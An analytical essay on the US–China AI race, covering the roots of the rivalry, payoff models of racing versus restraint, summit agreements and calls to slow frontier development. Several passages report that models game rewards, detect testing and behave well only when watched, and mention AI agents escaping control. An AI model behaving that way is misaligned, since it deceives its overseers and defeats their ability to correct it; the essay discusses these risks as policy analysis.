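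Several causes of the hostility are older than the competition over AI. Taiwan has divided the two governments since 1949. China's economy grew from about 12 percent of the size of America's in 2000 to more than 60 percent in 2017, which would worry power transition theorists even without AI. Many Americans blamed Chinese imports for lost factory jobs, and China built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea.

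| Date | Event | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | The US National Security Strategy accuses China of trying to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific | Minor |
| 2018–2019 | American tariffs come to cover about two-thirds of imports from China | Minor, as one of many technologies in dispute |
| 2020 | The two governments quarrel over Covid-19 and Hong Kong, and each closes one of the other's consulates | None |
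| August 2022 | China fires missiles into the waters around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visits the island | None |
| October 2022 | Washington bans sales of advanced AI chips to China | Central |
| February 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | None |
| April 2025 | Both countries raise tariffs on each other above 100 percent | Minor |
| May–November 2026 | Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen | On the agenda, as relations improve |

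American opinion followed a similar course. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 47 percent in 2017 to 82 percent in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. By 2025 it had fallen to 77 percent.

Chip policy is the best evidence on the other side. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, senior Biden officials came to believe after ChatGPT's release that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. Their policy came to centre on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. But the first ban came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, so fear of AGI better explains why the controls kept tightening than why they began.

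In 2026 the worst AI disputes coincided with progress elsewhere. Trump and Xi extended a trade truce in September and kept working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that in November they and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, despite divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade. That same week the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. One good year is weak evidence that the AI gap has not made the two countries more hostile, and Washington had a strong reason to be conciliatory while China could cut off US supplies of rare earths.

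A gap in AI gives states that already distrust each other new ways to hurt each other, but it does not cause hostility by itself. American models are further ahead of South Korea's and France's than of China's, yet nobody in Washington proposes to hold South Korea or France back. Without AI, the United States and China would probably still be rivals, but they would have fewer reasons to fight over chips.

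### One race or several

In July 2025 the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". A commission of the US Congress had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This language affects policy. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes the plan as one of a series of steps that began when Trump rescinded an order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think that the contest is not a race and would not be worth running even if it were one.

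Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once: the best models, computing power, the technology other countries adopt, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and vehicles. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American companies ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese companies ahead in selling cheaper, slightly weaker technology and putting AI into factories. In an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption.

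Chinese policy fits this description fairly well. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says China treats AI as infrastructure, has put it into ports, power grids and hospitals, and may already be years ahead in using it. That last claim goes further than the available figures on use support. The columnist Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon.

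How far China has chosen its course is less clear. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' direction to both Beijing's priorities and the industry's constraints. A company that cannot get enough chips has good reason to make small, cheap models even if it would prefer to make larger ones. If the constraints matter more than the priorities, China would move towards the American kind of race once it had the chips. Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 suggests that it was not desperate to run that race in 2026, although it may have wanted to run it later on its own chips.

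### Does Beijing want the frontier too?

Some evidence suggests that China is trying to lead in AI. In 2017 its government set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point towards superintelligence. His company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Rapley adds that Beijing does not intend to slow down just because Americans are worried about their own models.

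Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are unconvinced that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say that China's public statements and actions do not suggest such an effort. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they can use a foreign threat to argue against regulation or for subsidies.

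Ferguson takes the opposite view and sees little sign of an arms control agreement to restrain the two superpowers. The disagreement is partly about whether "China" means only the state or also the companies it supports. The state does not appear to have a crash programme for superintelligence, but several of these companies are trying to reach the frontier and remain within months of it. American officials can feel pressure from that even if they do not believe in a secret Chinese plan.

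Mutual suspicion could also start a race between the two countries. If Beijing concludes that Washington means to use superintelligence against it, it has a reason to speed up its own AI development, and Washington will then take that as proof that it was right. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that there is no finish line, because AI develops continuously and competitors can copy each advance. This is a good reason not to race, but it will reassure only the leaders who believe it.

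### When racing is rational

The trust dilemma that Katzke describes is better known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. In a stag hunt, an agreement can hold as long as each side expects the other to keep it. People who say restraint is impossible often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agreement fails because each side gains by breaking it.

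*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, shows how the danger of the technology can turn one game into the other. Suppose that the first country to build superintelligence gains *W* at its rival's expense if it keeps control of the AI. With probability *q* it loses control, and both countries then lose *D*. If neither builds it, both get 0. A country that races while its rival holds back can expect

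(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

This is positive only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. The table uses *W* = 10, *D* = 90 and an even chance of winning for each country if both race.

| Chance of losing control | Neither races | A country races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
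|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 |
| 20 percent | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 |

At 5 percent, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 0) or races (−4.5 instead of −14). At 20 percent, a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too, because racing alone would give it −10 instead of 0. But if the rival is racing, the country does better by racing too, with −18 instead of −26.

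At a risk of 20 percent, a country should therefore hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will do the same. At a risk of 11 percent, just above the threshold, it would need to be 90 percent sure. Inspections are most valuable in such cases, where the danger is large enough to make an agreement worthwhile but too small for either side to be comfortable trusting the other to keep it.

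The calculation depends on how large each government believes the risk is. If Beijing puts it at 20 percent and Washington puts it at 5 percent, Washington will race, and Beijing will race because it expects Washington to. The essay also treats a world without superintelligence as worth nothing to either country, which leaves out the medicines and economic growth that both would give up. Counting them would raise the threshold.

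*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), makes a different assumption about restraint. In its model, it is certain that exactly one country will develop AGI, and each government decides only whether to continue at the normal pace or speed up by moving resources away from safety. The other country can adopt the technology later, but benefits less than the first to succeed. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

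The spread of AI matters a great deal in this model because a country gains only the difference between *A* and *B* by coming first. Suppose that speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, but the extra danger lowers its payoff by 1. If *A* is 10 and *B* is 2, the expected gain from speeding up is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which outweighs the danger. If the follower can copy so much that *B* is 8, the expected gain is only 0.6, which does not. Fast copying therefore makes a reckless race less attractive, although it frustrates the leader.

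In Root's model, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, and playing the game repeatedly makes matters worse. This is surprising because repetition normally encourages cooperation, since a player that cheats can expect to be punished later. A plausible reason is that an AI breakthrough might leave the loser unable to punish the winner.

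The shared dangers that could make cooperation possible in Root's model accumulate over time. A government may find a 2 percent risk of losing control tolerable in any single year, but if the annual risk stays the same, the risk over ten years is 18 percent, well above the threshold in the example.

### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American attempt to reach superintelligence first would run three risks. The United States might lose the race. The race might cause a war, since each side would find it hard to tell who was ahead and might fear falling permanently behind. The winner might also lose control of the superintelligence it had built.

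Their third risk comes from a weakness in how developers train AI. Training rewards a model for doing what its trainers want, but it does not show why the model does it. A model that aims to please its trainers and one that behaves well only because it can tell it is being watched may look the same until someone gives them real power. Rendall and colleagues point out that current models already knowingly break rules to get reward and can often tell when they are being tested.

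A race makes this problem worse by leaving less time and fewer people and computers for safety research. It also encourages secrecy, so outsiders cannot spot mistakes, and makes the two countries less willing to work together on safety. The result may also depend on the least careful developer. If five developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of deciding against it, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one goes ahead.

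None of this establishes how likely a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues accept that the question is open, but argue that the possible harm is too great to ignore. Their case against racing is weaker for a government that expects control to be easy than for one that takes the danger seriously. They themselves say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about the problem.

### The case for staying ahead

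The best argument for a lead is that it allows time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by pausing to make its AI safe. A country eight months ahead could spend three months on extra testing and still finish first, but a country one month ahead could not. He thinks Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

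In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. This is reasonable up to a point, because defenders with better models can find and repair flaws first. The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable.

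Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan requires a great deal to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then accept American terms. The American government would have to use its lead to improve safety. It would also have to refrain from using superintelligence against its own citizens, since a monopoly on the technology could help an American dictator as easily as a foreign one.

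These objections are serious, but a lead can still improve safety if rules make the leader use it for that purpose. A company that is eight months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and without such rules it will feel unable to stop.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

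At the Washington summit of September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House, which calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. According to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to use that term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American statement beside the Chinese government's, which has nearly the same wording but uses "AI".

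Fortune reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts valued the new working-level contacts. The channel could help after an accident that might otherwise look like an attack, such as an AI agent escaping its operator's control and damaging foreign computers. Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But by mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

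The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

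This would go beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major military actions". A rule that covered only major operations would not stop a drone from choosing its own target in a small one. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, so for now the details come from an American television interview.

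### Calls to slow down

Some of the pressure for restraint comes from people who build AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research. They mainly asked for the means to slow down, such as reliable ways to check what other developers are doing. The US and Chinese governments would both need such checks before they could trust an agreement.

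Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out his proposal for a law covering the leading American companies. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

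David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic can afford compliance costs that might put a smaller competitor out of business. But the waiting period would most burden the company with the strongest model, which in November 2026 was arguably Anthropic.

The more difficult objection is that China might not wait. Rapley expects Beijing to answer that Americans are welcome to slow down their own AI. The delay might set research back less than it seems to, however, because researchers could keep using the older model. If the new model would make research 1.3 times as fast, they would need 90 days to do what would otherwise take 69, a setback of three weeks. If it would double their speed, the setback would be 45 days. A five-month lead could survive several three-week setbacks,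 but repeated 45-day setbacks would eliminate it.

Chinese officials have begun to describe the danger in similar terms. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, and Beijing may hope to persuade Americans to slow down while Chinese developers catch up. But if Chinese leaders believe its warnings, they have moved closer to the beliefs that make restraint rational.

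### Is a wide gap or a narrow one better for an agreement?

Aschenbrenner thinks a close race makes arms control very unstable. When two countries are level, either could break an agreement and reach superintelligence before the other noticed. If inspectors take three months to detect cheating, a country that began eight months ahead will probably still be ahead when they do, but one that began a month ahead may not be.

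A wide gap gives the leader less reason to want an agreement. In the stag hunt example, suppose the United States would win nine races out of ten. If the risk of losing control is 5 percent, the United States can expect to gain 3.1 when both countries race, so it prefers the race to a joint halt. China would expect to lose 12.1, so it would strongly prefer the halt. If the risk is 20 percent, the United States would accept restraint too, but it would need to be 59 percent confident that China was holding back, compared with 44 percent in an even race. China would need to be only 14 percent confident that the United States was holding back.

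The nuclear record is mixed. Negotiations failed in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on the bomb. In 1963, when it had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries and Britain banned most nuclear tests. The two superpowers did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. That agreement depended on counting missile silos by satellite, a method that cannot measure an AI model's abilities.

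The present gap of five to nine months probably makes a long joint halt difficult, because a lead of that size lets American leaders believe they are winning but still fear that a hidden Chinese project could overtake them. Agreements that do not change who is ahead have a better chance. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States would gain nothing from a Chinese AI that its own developers could not control, just as it had nothing to gain from a stolen Soviet bomb.
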